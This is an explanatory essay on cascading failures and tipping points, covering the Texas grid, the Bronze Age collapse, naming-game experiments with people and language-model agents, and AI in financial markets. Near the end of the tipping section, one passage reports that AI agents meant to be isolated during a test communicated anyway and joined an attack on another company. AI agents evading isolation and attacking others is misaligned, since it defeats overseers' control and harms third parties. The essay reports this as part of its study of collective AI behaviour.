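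The power cuts that saved the Texas grid from complete collapse were themselves deadly. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*. The state later counted 246 deaths from the storm, many of them from cold. The Iberian blackout cut off more than ten times as many people but probably killed fewer, because it was short and the weather was mild. A complete collapse in Texas would have been long and in freezing weather. Spain had power from France within minutes, whereas Texas would have had to restart almost alone, with many of its plants frozen. The head of ERCOT said afterwards that this could have taken weeks.

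## The fall of the Late Bronze Age states

The Hittite Empire, the Mycenaean palaces of Greece and the trading city of Ugarit all fell within a few decades of 1200 BC, and none of them recovered. The region did not have a trade network comparable to theirs again until about 800 BC. Many scholars think that each fall helped to cause the next, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that the states fell.

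### The states and their trade

The Hittites ruled most of Anatolia (modern Turkey) and northern Syria. Egypt controlled the southern Levant, and Assyria and Babylonia divided Mesopotamia between them. Greece had much smaller kingdoms, which archaeologists call Mycenaean, each run from a palace. Cyprus mostly governed itself, and Ugarit, a port on the Syrian coast, owed loyalty to the Hittites.

The Late Bronze Age states all needed bronze, which is about nine parts copper to one part tin, and the two metals rarely occur in the same place. The copper came from Cyprus and the tin from Turkey or Central Asia, according to *Are civilizations destined to collapse?* (Linkov, Galaitsi and colleagues, 2024). Merchants also traded grain, timber, glass, ivory and pottery, and kings exchanged brides and military aid. The archaeologist Eric Cline, who co-wrote that paper, has counted at least 175 exchanges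 between 28 states and cities.

Kings and temples owned much of the land, collected its surplus, and used that surplus to pay soldiers, craftsmen and scribes. When a palace fell, its administration collapsed too. In Greece, writing also disappeared, because palace clerks had been almost the only people who used it. Most of the dates in the table come from an overview by the historian Bret Devereaux in *Collections* (2026).

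| State | Around 1200 BC | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mycenaean kingdoms | Nearly all the palaces fell, about 1200–1180 | No palaces or writing for centuries, though people stayed in Athens |
| Hittite Empire | Broke up, gone by about 1170 | Small successor states in the south-east and northern Syria |
| Ugarit | Burned about 1190 | Abandoned |
| Egypt | Civil war about 1188, then invasions, which it repelled | Lost its power abroad; the dynasty fell in 1077 |
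| Assyria | Lost territory | Built a new empire from the 9th century BC |
| Babylonia | Declined; invaders ended its dynasty in the 1150s | Survived under new rulers |

### The proposed causes

The remaining explanations for the collapse are drought, invasion, earthquakes, revolt and the loss of trade. Scholars once also blamed a mass migration of Greek-speaking Dorians into Greece, but they dropped the idea after Michael Ventris showed in 1952 that the Mycenaeans already wrote in Greek. Hekla, a volcano in Iceland, erupted in 1159 BC at the earliest, too late to have caused the collapse.

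The best-known invaders are the Sea Peoples, a modern name for several groups that appear in Egyptian inscriptions. In one inscription, the pharaoh Ramesses III claims to have defeated them after they destroyed the Hittites. His account may not be reliable, since pharaohs always claimed victory in their inscriptions, and excavations at the Hittite capital, Hattusa, indicate that the court left before the city was burned. Some of the raiders may have come from places that had already collapsed, which would make them a result of the crisis as well as a cause.

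Cline argues that no single cause was enough. These societies had already survived the eruption of Santorini and a major conflict between Egypt and the Hittites. In an article for the Biblical Archaeology Society, he calls what happened a "systems collapse", in which each problem made the others worse. In *Systemic risk and resilience*, he and Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of societies, suggest that drought, war, rebellion and earthquakes struck several places at around the same time. In their account, the loss of key cities then disrupted trade and cut the revenue of other states, which led to more rebellion, migration and war. Devereaux adds that a king cut off from trade could no longer get bronze for his army or the luxuries that kept his nobles loyal.

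This is plausible, but an explanation that combines every known cause would fit almost any course of events. A drought could also have brought down several states without any contagion between them, and the geography suggests that drought caused at least part of the damage. Devereaux points out that the collapse was worst in Greece, Anatolia and the Levant, where farmers relied on rain, and milder in Egypt and Mesopotamia, where they irrigated their fields from rivers.

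### Three dry years in Anatolia

Lake sediments and cave deposits show that the region became drier over generations, but societies can often adapt to slow change. These records also rarely show conditions in a single year. *Severe multi-year drought coincident with Hittite collapse around 1198–1196 bc* (Manning, Kocik and colleagues, 2023) uses juniper timbers from Gordion, about 230 kilometres west of Hattusa, to look for sudden droughts. Junipers grow narrower rings in dry years. The timbers include about 18 trees that were alive in 1200 BC.

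The tree rings for 1198, 1197 and 1196 BC were all among the narrowest 6.25% in a 701-year record. The researchers used that cut-off because a nearby weather station recorded less than 250 mm of rain, roughly the minimum for growing cereals, in 6.25% of years between 1929 and 2009. Rings this narrow occurred three years in a row only twice more in the whole record, and there was no other case of even two in a row between about 1270 and 1135 BC. The carbon in four of the trees also points to a dry spell that peaked around 1195 BC.

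Farmers in the region expected bad harvests and stored enough grain to get through about one. Brita Lorentzen, one of the researchers, explains in Cyprus Mail's *Tree study shows how drought may have doomed ancient Hittite empire* (2023) that three failures in a row would have left people with nothing to eat. The state would have lost its taxes and much of its army. The Hittite heartland was far from the sea, and nobody could have brought in enough grain over land to feed it. Three dry years spread over a generation might have done little lasting harm.

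Narrow rings are an imperfect guide to rainfall. No junipers grow near Gordion today, so the researchers could not compare ring widths with local weather records. In south-western Turkey, where this comparison is possible, only six of the ten years with the driest late springs between 1931 and 2000 produced rings in the narrowest 13%.

The dates of the drought are more certain than the date of the collapse. Matching tree-ring patterns puts the years in exact order, but the whole sequence could be about three years too early or too late. Another dating scheme would move it about three years later. The Hittites had fallen by the time of Ramesses III's inscription about his eighth year, which was 1188 BC on one chronology and 1177 BC on another. The empire may therefore have collapsed just after the drought or nearly twenty years later. Manning and colleagues favour the earlier date, which recent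 historical and radiocarbon work supports.

They conclude that the drought contributed to the empire's fall but was not the only cause. Nine surviving texts mention famine or grain shortages in Hittite lands, and all of them probably date from before 1200 BC, so the trouble had begun before the drought. Çadır Höyük, a small settlement about 70 kilometres from Hattusa, adapted and carried on.

### A stress test of the Bronze Age network

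Linkov and colleagues used a computer model to test whether the fall of one or two states could have brought down the rest. Its ten members are nine regions and the city of Ugarit. Drawing mainly on Cline's book *1177 B.C.*, the researchers graded the links between members from one to four and kept only the two strongest grades, which left 21 political links and 27 commercial ones. A member collapses if it has fewer than two surviving allies or loses more than two-thirds of its trade links. As in the paired networks of Buldyrev and colleagues, a member that fails in one network, political or commercial, also fails in the other.

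The researchers then removed every possible combination of one to four members. Removing a single member never brought down more than one other. Of the 45 possible pairs, 27 brought down no other members when removed, and 15 brought down one or two of the remaining eight. Removing Egypt and Ugarit together brought down five. Removing the Hittites along with either Egypt or Ugarit brought down all eight of the others.

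Because Egypt did not actually collapse, Linkov and colleagues set aside the pairing of Egypt and the Hittites and focused on the Hittites and Ugarit. In the run where those two fall first, western Anatolia, Cyprus and Canaan fall next because they lack allies, and then mainland Greece and Crete fall because they lack trade. By this point Egypt has lost six of its eight trade links, so it falls too, followed by Assyria and Babylonia.

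The model shows only that a chain reaction was possible under these rules, not that one happened, because the rules assume that failure passes along the links. The researchers also chose the minimum number of allies by trial. With a minimum of one, the network was too robust to be interesting, and with three it fell apart before they had removed any members. The trade rule mattered less, and stricter versions gave similar results. They would have preferred to let a state fail when it lost its only source of an essential good, but too little evidence survives about who supplied what. Shortages of such goods caused much of the damage in Japan in 2011.

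The results only partly fit the history. Linkov and colleagues take some support from the fact that Egypt, Assyria and Babylonia, which survived, fall last in the model. But if Egypt's survival rules out a scenario in which it collapses first, it should also count against one in which it collapses last. The three survivors were also the states that Devereaux classes as irrigated, so drought explains their survival equally well. The model's order of collapse is also doubtful, since some Greek palaces fell before Ugarit did. A later paper, *Navigating the precipice* by Galaitsi, Trump and colleagues, presents the cascade as a hypothesis, which seems right.

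### Destructions that never happened

If the collapse spread from place to place, archaeologists should in principle be able to trace it by dating the ruins. Millek (2023), in *Destruction and Its Impact on Ancient Societies*, found that much of the record they would need is wrong. Over 150 years, archaeologists had attributed 153 destructions at 148 sites to the time around 1200 BC, and Millek rejects 94 of them. Hazor burned earlier, around 1250 BC, and Lachish later, around 1130 BC. A layer of ash at Tyre probably came from cooking, and the burning in a building at Amman came from its hearth. The destruction at Kaman-Kalehöyük in Turkey dates from the 18th century BC. Millek found very little destruction on Cyprus.

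Millek concludes that the end of the Bronze Age was less dramatic and took longer than most accounts suggest. This undermines the picture of invaders sweeping from city to city. It weakens the idea of a cascade less, because a state can lose its trade and taxes without anyone burning its cities. A bigger problem for that idea is that nobody can reliably tell which state fell first. Researchers could follow the Swing riots from parish to parish each week, but Bronze Age dates can be off by ten years, about as long as the gaps between some of the collapses.

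### Recovery

Some scholars now prefer the term "transformation" to "collapse". The sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt wrote that ancient states do not collapse, if collapse means the complete end of a political system and its civilisation. Cline (2024), in *Resilience and Rebirth*, replies that the Mycenaeans and the Hittites did collapse in this sense, even though some of their traditions survived.

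Other societies did well. The ports of Sidon and Byblos escaped destruction, and Phoenician traders profited from the disorder, according to *'After 1177 B.C.' describes how societies fared when the Bronze Age ended* (Science News). The Phoenicians also spread an alphabet that was much easier to learn than the old scripts. Iron, which people could find closer to home, gradually replaced bronze.

A prolonged change in climate may explain the long absence of palaces in Greece more simply than hysteresis does. Several climate records suggest that the region stayed cooler and drier for up to 300 years, and *Climate, peace, and conflict—past and present*, a review of research on climate and conflict, notes that climate change complicated the recovery. If the pressure never eased, the failure to recover is weak evidence of hysteresis. Better evidence would come from a place where the old institutions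 stayed absent even after good harvests returned.

### Who lost when the palaces fell

In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp (2025) argues that people mourn ancient collapses because they see them from the perspective of the rich. Palaces, monuments and official writing survive, while farmers leave few traces. He calls this the "1 per cent view of history". Most early states took grain and labour by force, so he thinks many of their subjects were better off without them.

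In *The rewards of ruin*, Kemp reports skeletal evidence that Mycenaean kings were on average about 6 centimetres taller than peasants. After the Bronze Age states fell, men across the eastern Mediterranean began to grow taller, and women's heights, which had been rising slowly, rose faster. He suggests that people kept more of their grain, ate more meat and caught fewer diseases once they had left the cities.

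Kemp accepts that collapse also had victims. A study of 3,539 skeletons from the Near East found two waves of violence, one when the first states formed and another at the end of the Bronze Age. Estimates of population loss range from 40% to 60% in Greece and up to 75% in Babylonia. He thinks these are probably too high, because archaeologists struggle to tell whether people died or moved away. By his figures, Syria's recent civil war displaced about 20 times as many people as it killed.

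Height is an unreliable measure of who gained. If many people died, the survivors could have grown taller because they had more land each, and their height doesn't reflect the harm to those who died. Kemp mentions this effect, but he also reads the evidence in a way that is hard to contradict. He treats both taller women after the Bronze Age and shorter women after the Black Death as signs of better living conditions, explaining the second case on the grounds that well-fed girls reach puberty sooner and stop growing earlier. His other main example is the Roman Empire, but *Heights across the Last 2,000 Years in England* (2018) found the opposite pattern in England, where people grew taller under Roman rule and shorter in the centuries after it. Kings and their officials clearly lost a great deal around 1200 BC, but whether farmers gained is still uncertain.

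### Would a modern society fall harder?

Kemp expects a modern collapse to be far worse, because people now depend much more on the systems that would fail. In Somalia, the rate of deaths in childbirth fell by 30% in the decade after a brutal government collapsed in 1991, and extreme poverty fell by almost 20%, although fewer children went to school. He does not think the same would happen in Denmark, where the state does far more for its citizens.

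A Mycenaean farmer could keep growing food after the local palace burned. Today more than half the world's people live in cities, and governments hold about 10,000 nuclear warheads. *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer's profile of Kemp, reports that Kemp compares modern society to a "rungless ladder", from which people fall further the higher they have climbed. Kemp also thinks a self-inflicted global collapse is the most likely outcome, partly because inequality usually rose before past societies declined. This argument is weaker, because most ancient states were very unequal and all eventually ended, so their history is a poor guide to when a modern state will end.

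Modern states also have defences that the Hittites lacked. They can ship grain across oceans and guarantee bank deposits, and their neighbours can help restart their power grids. But most of this help has to come from places that still function, as it did in Japan after the earthquake and in Spain after the blackout, so it would not be available in a collapse that reached every country at once.

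## Experiments on tipping with people and with AI agents

The end of the Bronze Age happened once, so nobody can test whether it would have gone differently if Ugarit had survived. In a laboratory, researchers can start many small groups from the same state, change one thing and see which groups tip. The best-known experiments use a simple game about words, first with people and more recently with AI agents. They provide cleaner evidence of tipping points than any historical case, although usually the only change is in which name a group uses.

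### The naming game

In the naming game, two players who can't talk to each other each propose a name for the same object. They gain if the names match and lose if they don't, and then each meets a new partner. Players get no reward for agreement across the whole group. Most pairs fail at first, but players tend to repeat a name that has just worked and to drop one that hasn't. A name that gets slightly ahead by luck therefore produces more matches, so more players adopt it, until everybody uses it. The result is a convention, a behaviour that people follow because others do, even though another would have worked as well.

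Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, used the game to look for a critical mass, the smallest group whose behaviour is enough to change everyone else's. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. Each group had to name a face in a photograph. Each player earned 10 cents for a match and lost 10 cents for a mismatch. Players didn't know how many others were in the group or whom they were playing.

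Once nearly everyone in a group used the same name, the researchers' confederates all began to enter a different one, and kept entering it whatever their partners did. The researchers tried committed minorities of between 15% and 35%. In the five groups where the minority was below 25%, the old name survived, and on average only 6% of the ordinary players were using the new one at the end. In the five groups where it was between 25% and 31%, at least 72% of the ordinary players adopted the new name. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more confederate than the minority that failed.

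Ten groups is a small sample, and no group had a minority between 21% and 25%. But the researchers had used a model to predict a threshold of about 25%, which makes the result more convincing than the data alone would. *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) describes the model, in which each player remembers the last 12 names that partners used and picks the most common one.

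A simplified version shows where the number comes from. Let *C* be the committed share of the group and *x* the share of all plays that use the new name. Let *T*(*x*) be the chance that the new name fills most of an ordinary player's memory, with a coin toss if it fills exactly half. The share of plays that use the new name then becomes

*C* + (1 − *C*)*T*(*x*).

When *C* is 21%, the new name's share rises to about 23% and stops, because only about 2% of ordinary players happen to have met enough confederates to change their minds. When *C* is 25%, the share rises slowly at first, from 25% to 27.6%, 29.0% and 30.1%, then faster until everyone has switched. The threshold is about 24.2%, the same as in the researchers' full simulations. As in Granovetter's riot, the group tips when the curve no longer touches the diagonal. The slow start also explains why some groups with minorities just above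 the threshold had not switched completely when the game ended.

The threshold depends on the model's assumptions. If players remember 100 names instead of 12, the critical mass rises to about 40%. If they like the new name twice as much as the old one, it falls below 10%. Centola and colleagues say they don't expect 25% to be a universal value.

### When people want change and don't get it

The naming game can't explain why people keep a norm that most of them dislike, because its players have no reason to prefer one name. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied that problem with 1,020 students in 54 small societies, most with 20 members. In each period the students met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue. Then their preferences switched, one by one and at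 random, until everyone would have earned more from green.

When two people chose different colours, both paid a penalty, and the one with the less common colour paid more. Whoever tried green first therefore paid the most. The researchers told everyone how preferences would change, so nobody had reason to think they were alone in wanting green.

In the researchers' model, a person's threshold for switching to green is

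*f* = ½ − ½(1 + γ)*b*/*p*.

Here *b* is the gain from choosing one's preferred colour, *p* is the maximum penalty, and γ is the number of periods by which the person thinks their own switch would speed up the change. The society's tipping point is the threshold of someone who expects to make no difference (γ = 0). If the tipping point is 43%, a person will go first only if they think it would bring the change forward by more than six periods. At 30%, one and a half periods is enough. Assuming people have plausible beliefs, the model predicts that nearly all societies with a tipping point below about 35% will change and nearly all those above it will not.

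| What the researchers varied | Tipping point | Societies that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Larger gain from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Nothing (baseline) | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Members set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Information about preferences in other societies | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller society | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for early movers | 43% | 3 of 6 |
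| Faster news of others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The model was right about 23 of the 24 societies in the first four rows (96%) and all ten of Centola's groups. But the first four rows are a less demanding test than the 96% suggests, because three of them had fixed tipping points of 23%, 30% and 43%. For those societies, any cut-off between 30% and 43% would have done as well as 35%.

In the last five rows the tipping point stayed at 43%, and 16 of the 30 societies changed anyway. Andreoni and colleagues attribute most of this to higher values of γ, since a poll makes people more confident that others will follow. That is reasonable, but they estimated those values from what the societies did. To predict a real change, someone would have to know what people expect of one another, and Kuran's main point about revolutions was that outsiders usually don't.

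The bad norm persisted in the baseline because the first people to switch bore most of the cost. By the end almost everyone wanted green, yet no more than 20% of any baseline society ever chose it. Hidden opinions, the obstacle to change in Kuran's theory, were not needed to sustain the norm. Most people who led a change earned less than they would have if everyone had stayed with blue, even when the change succeeded. In separate tests, these leaders tended to take more risks and dislike conforming.

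The societies that set their own penalties are the most troubling case, because they could have set low penalties for change but chose high ones. In an article for VoxEU, the researchers explain that people who still preferred blue began by choosing high penalties for anyone who deviated. People who preferred green then raised their penalties too, to avoid the costly period when the group is split evenly between blue and green. Those who had just lost money in a mismatch were especially likely to raise them. Change failed in five of the six societies, even though nearly everyone would eventually have gained from it.

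Paying the early movers produced more of them in every society, but only half of the societies tipped. The reward had no effect on the people who were almost ready to follow, which left the same kind of gap that stops the riot in Granovetter's second crowd. Faster news mostly discouraged people, because anyone who tried green could see at once that hardly anyone else had. The poll worked better because it gave everyone the same reason to expect a change at the same time.

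### The same game with language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran the naming game with AI agents instead of people. Each group consisted of 24 copies of the same large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and the agents chose letters of the alphabet. Each agent's instructions contained the rules, the points for a match or mismatch and a record of its last five games, but no mention of a group.

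All four models the researchers tried reached a convention, three of them within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents took about as many rounds as groups of 24.

By chance alone, each letter should have won about equally often, but some won far more than others. In one test with the letters Q and M, agents based on Meta's Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first game, which is indistinguishable from chance. By their third game they chose it 56.3% of the time. The difference came from how they reacted to failure. After two mismatches, an agent whose latest partner had said M chose M 85% of the time, but with the letters reversed, an agent chose Q only 45% of the time. Small differences like this accumulated as the agents met, giving the group a strong preference that testing one agent in its first game would not have revealed.

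This collective bias also changed the critical mass. The researchers started groups in full agreement on one letter and added committed agents, which always gave the other letter. Groups were harder to move from the letter they tended to favour than from the other one. Across models and letters, the critical mass ranged from 2%, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67%, a majority. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the letter they favoured less even without committed agents.

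A tipping point of 25% for people therefore can't be carried over to AI agents, or even from one convention to another in the same group. The human experiment might also have found that the tipping point varies between conventions if it had compared more names. Its confederates used names that had often won in earlier games, so the contest was roughly even by design.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubted that the agents had developed conventions spontaneously. The text used to train language models probably includes research on this game, so the agents might have been repeating known results. When Barrie and Törnberg described the set-up to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and correctly answered that the best move after a match is to repeat it. Many also predicted that the players would end up agreeing.

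In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answered that the models had misunderstood the situation. When asked whether they faced one partner or a whole population, all the models they tested said one partner. If agents had followed the advice for that case and stuck to the first letter that worked, the group would not have reached agreement, because different pairs start with different letters. A memorised script would also not explain why agents that had already agreed on a letter gave it up when a minority used another.

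The reply is convincing about the bias and the tipping. The criticism is stronger against using such agents as stand-ins for people, because a model trained on text about human conventions is poor evidence of how humans form them. The origin of the behaviour matters less for AI safety, since a group of agents that can tip is a risk whether or not its members learned the behaviour from research papers.

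Group size also matters. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) found that a larger group could strengthen or override its members' preferences, and that the effect did not simply grow in step with the number of agents. A test on a few agents may therefore wrongly predict how a few thousand would behave.

In *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), the same team then examined many pairs of conventions, using language-model agents and a mathematical model of very large populations. In one population of agents, based on a DeepSeek model, a committed group of 3% was enough to replace one convention with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. Stability therefore depends on which two conventions are competing, and a convention that easily withstands one rival may give way to another.

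Some changes were easier through an intermediate convention than directly, and a few were possible only that way. Fewer than 10% of the routes with one intermediate step lowered the total commitment needed, a smaller share than if the same thresholds had been shuffled at random among the pairs. Still, a developer who tests a population only against direct challenges could overestimate how stable it is.

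Letters and labels have no content, so opinions may not tip in the same way. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, told each agent in a group which of two opinions the others held and asked it to pick one. They tested nine models on a hundred pairs of opinions. A pull towards the majority and the model's own leaning on the question explained nearly all the results. Where the leaning was strong, the group returned to it from almost any starting point. For example, agents based on one Google model always came back to favouring renewable energy over fossil fuels.

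Where the pull of the majority was stronger, the group could settle on either opinion, depending on where it started. Outside pressure could then push it from one opinion to the other, where it stayed after the pressure had gone. This hysteresis occurred even though the agents had no memory of earlier rounds and the only record of the past was what the other agents currently said. De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it holds the opposite of the opinion it would have reached from an even start. This meaning is narrower than the usual one in AI safety, since the opinion reached from an even start may be no better than the other one.

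### From words to institutions

Publicity for the experiments with people presented the results as advice on social change. In *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, the Annenberg School for Communication, where Centola works, suggested that a committed minority could reduce energy use and workplace sexual harassment, or spread online bullying and racism. Centola told Research Live, in *Tip the balance*, that companies could eliminate sexism from office culture "if only a few more people join the cause".

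The experiment doesn't support so strong a claim. Players who gave up the old name lost only the habit of using it, while a manager who benefits from a sexist office has a reason to defend it. The confederates were also unusually safe, because nobody could dismiss them, arrest them or persuade them to stop, and the other players couldn't tell who they were. In Leipzig and Daraa, what happened to the first people to act strongly influenced whether others followed.

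Group identity could matter just as much. Players met at random and had no reason to care who had introduced the new name. In a real dispute, people may reject a behaviour because of who promotes it, and then a more visible minority could meet more resistance. The experiments don't test this. Centola and colleagues acknowledge that emotional attachment to a custom can make people slower to give it up. They model this as a stronger preference for the old name, which raises the critical mass only slightly. But an attachment that grows when someone attacks the custom would need a different model.

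Estimates of critical mass from outside the laboratory vary widely. Researchers who study women in leadership have suggested 30% to 40%, whereas Flint Ashery and colleagues cite studies in which minorities as small as 0.3% set off changes in language or social behaviour. Part of this range probably reflects real differences between settings. But a researcher who counts the early supporters of a successful change will miss the minorities of the same size that failed, whereas an experiment can include them.

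Norms that people enforce with punishment also differ from conventions that they follow for convenience. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (Ye and Zino, 2024) gives the example of footbinding in China, where families bound girls' feet because unbound daughters had poorer chances of marriage. The Manchu government began trying to abolish the practice in 1665, but most women in northern rural counties still had bound feet at the start of the 20th century. It then disappeared within about 30 years.

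The speed of the ending looks like tipping, but the two and a half centuries before it show how little an official ban can do while people are still penalized for being different. Laws sometimes start a change, but Andrighetto and Vriens (2022) point out in *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* that such laws often result from attitudes that have already shifted, which makes it hard to say what the law contributed.

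In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated committed minorities that moved around a network. Under most conditions, the minority won if the simulation ran long enough, partly because the rules let ordinary members change their minds but not committed ones. The minority also eventually wins in Centola's model, although one well below the critical mass might need longer than any real society would last. Real activists give up, grow old or compromise, so for an actual institution the useful question is often how long a change would take.

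For AI agents, the gap between the laboratory and the world is smaller in one respect, because companies already use agents built on language models. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another during a test communicated anyway, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company, according to a report by the independent evaluator METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). But the agents in the naming game had no tools and no task beyond matching a partner, and most ran on models far less capable than today's best. Each population also consisted of copies of a single model. Flint and colleagues note that real systems mix models from different developers, whose goals only partly agree, and that replacing some of the models in a population could create new weaknesses.

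## AI in financial markets

Trading programs have operated in financial markets for decades, and a growing number use AI. People who warn about AI in finance often conflate two different dangers. The first is that AI systems that trade or give advice could spread a shock, for example by all selling at once. The second is that investors have put so much money into AI companies that a loss of confidence in them would itself be a shock, even if no AI system placed a trade.

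### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented case of computer programs spreading a shock is older than modern AI. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official report by the staffs of two American regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, reconstructs the crash almost second by second.

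Investors were already nervous about Greece's debts. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. By 2:30 p.m. the standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk to $2.65 billion, from nearly $6 billion that morning. At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It finished in 20 minutes, though the company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts.

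Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long. At 2:41 they began to sell what they had bought. Their trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but here the high-frequency traders were passing the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. By then standing offers to buy had fallen to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped 1.7% in about 15 seconds.

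At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reports a fall of 5.1% in the 13 minutes before the halt and a rise of 6.4% in the 23 minutes after it. The fund's program had sold only about 35,000 contracts before the halt, and it sold the rest by about 2:51, while prices were climbing. Since a similar amount of selling did no visible harm once buyers had returned, the size of the sale can't explain the crash without the feedback.

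Individual shares had a second crisis just as the E-mini began to recover. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy had systems that paused automatically after a large price move, leaving staff to decide whether to resume trading. Some feared a catastrophe that they had not yet heard about. A significant number withdrew, so some orders met only placeholder quotes, which firms post because the rules require them to quote a price. A few shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. Over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their earlier price, but more than 20,000 trades were at prices at least 60% away from the earlier price. The exchanges cancelled those trades after the market closed. By about 3:00 most prices were back to normal, and the main indices ended the day about 3% down.

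The exchange's pause stopped both buying and selling, which gave buyers time to return. When firms paused their own trading, the market lost buyers but stayed open to sellers. Spanish power plants similarly protected themselves by disconnecting, which left the rest of the grid worse off.

Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the 2010 Flash Crash but made it worse by taking the last remaining offers ahead of slower traders. They also think such events probably do little to stop markets from allocating money and risk. For a few minutes, each fall in prices led to a larger one (a loop gain above one), but prices then returned close to their earlier level (almost no hysteresis).

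### Artificial investors in a simulated fund

The programs of 2010 followed fixed rules. To see what AI systems might do in a run, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper published by the European Central Bank in May 2026, put them in charge of investments in a simulated mutual fund. Fifty investors each own a share, and 30 of them can withdraw early. An investor who withdraws gets 1. To raise that 1 in a hurry, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, and those who stay bear the cost. If *W* investors withdraw, each one who stays gets

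2θ(50 − 1.25*W*)/(50 − *W*),

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund's investments. When θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody withdraws, exactly 1 if 20 others do, and 0.79 if all 29 others do. Below 0.5 everyone should withdraw, and above about 0.77 everyone should stay. In between, as with Diamond's bank depositors, the best choice depends on what the others do.

The researchers first used Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. Each program keeps a running estimate of the payoff from withdrawing and from staying, usually picks the option with the higher estimate, and experiments less over time. After 500,000 rounds, the programs had learned to withdraw when θ was below about 0.56 and to stay otherwise.

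The researchers then made the fund risky by making θ the probability that the investments would pay off. If the investments failed, anyone who had stayed got nothing. The average payoff was unchanged, so risk-neutral investors should have behaved as before. Instead, the programs withdrew far more often, even from funds so sound that staying paid better on average whatever the others did.

This happened because the programs learned from individual results rather than averages, and each new result made up a tenth of the updated estimate. When θ is 0.8 and everyone stays, staying pays 1.6 on average. Five failures in a row cut an estimate of 1.6 to 0.94, less than the 1 from withdrawing. The chance that any given five rounds all fail is one in 3,125, but such a run is almost certain over hundreds of thousands of rounds. After that, the program rarely tries staying again, so it rarely gets the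 results that would correct its estimate. Researchers call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark about a cat that gets burned once and then avoids even cold stoves. Because a failure hits everyone who stayed, the investors' estimates also tend to fall together.

The effect was weaker when a failure caused smaller losses, and slower learning only delayed it. Anand and colleagues accept that programs which kept experimenting at a constant rate would judge the fund more accurately, but argue that experiments cost money and real firms would cut back on them too. The result therefore depends on an assumption about how the programs are trained, and a careful firm could train them differently.

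The language models behaved quite differently. Thirty copies of DeepSeek's R1 model received the same instructions, and each made one decision. They calculated almost perfectly how many withdrawals would make staying a mistake, and the risk of failure hardly affected them. But in the middle range of θ, their predictions of what the others would do differed. Some predicted that everyone would stay, while others withdrew because they predicted withdrawals or as a precaution, so the fund lost part of its money.

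When each copy instead received a slightly different private estimate of θ, it assumed that the others would withdraw below some cut-off. Theory predicts a cut-off of about 0.57, and the copies came close to it. This made them more predictable, but they could still do harm because a fund with θ between 0.5 and 0.57 is worth keeping if nobody withdraws.

The experiment was narrow because it tested copies of a single model, each making one decision. Unlike customers of Silicon Valley Bank, the copies could not see one another withdraw. The results also depended on the wording of the instructions, as fewer copies chose the equivalent of withdrawing when the researchers removed all mention of funds and investors.

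### When many firms use the same model

Richter (2026), in *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability*, quotes a speech that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gave in Milan on 16 November 2026. Barr warned that traders who rely on a few similar models, trained on similar data, may all react to news in the same way. A flaw in one model could then affect many firms, and somebody who planted a false story could mislead all of them at once.

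Funds that follow the same AI model may all sell at once, even if the model is good. Suppose 100 funds each have a 5% chance of selling on a piece of bad news. If they decide independently, about five will sell, and the chance that 20 or more do is less than one in a million. If they all follow the same model, then one time in 20 all 100 sell. The average number of sellers is still five. Each fund is also no more likely to sell than before, so a regulator who inspected the funds one at a time would find nothing wrong.

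Simultaneous selling by AI models is a common shock, like the CrowdStrike outage. It becomes a cascade only if falling prices make the models, or anyone else, sell again. Firms that depend on the same outside provider could also lose their systems together if it fails. In a November 2024 report, the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators and central banks, listed dependence on a few providers and correlated trading among the main dangers.

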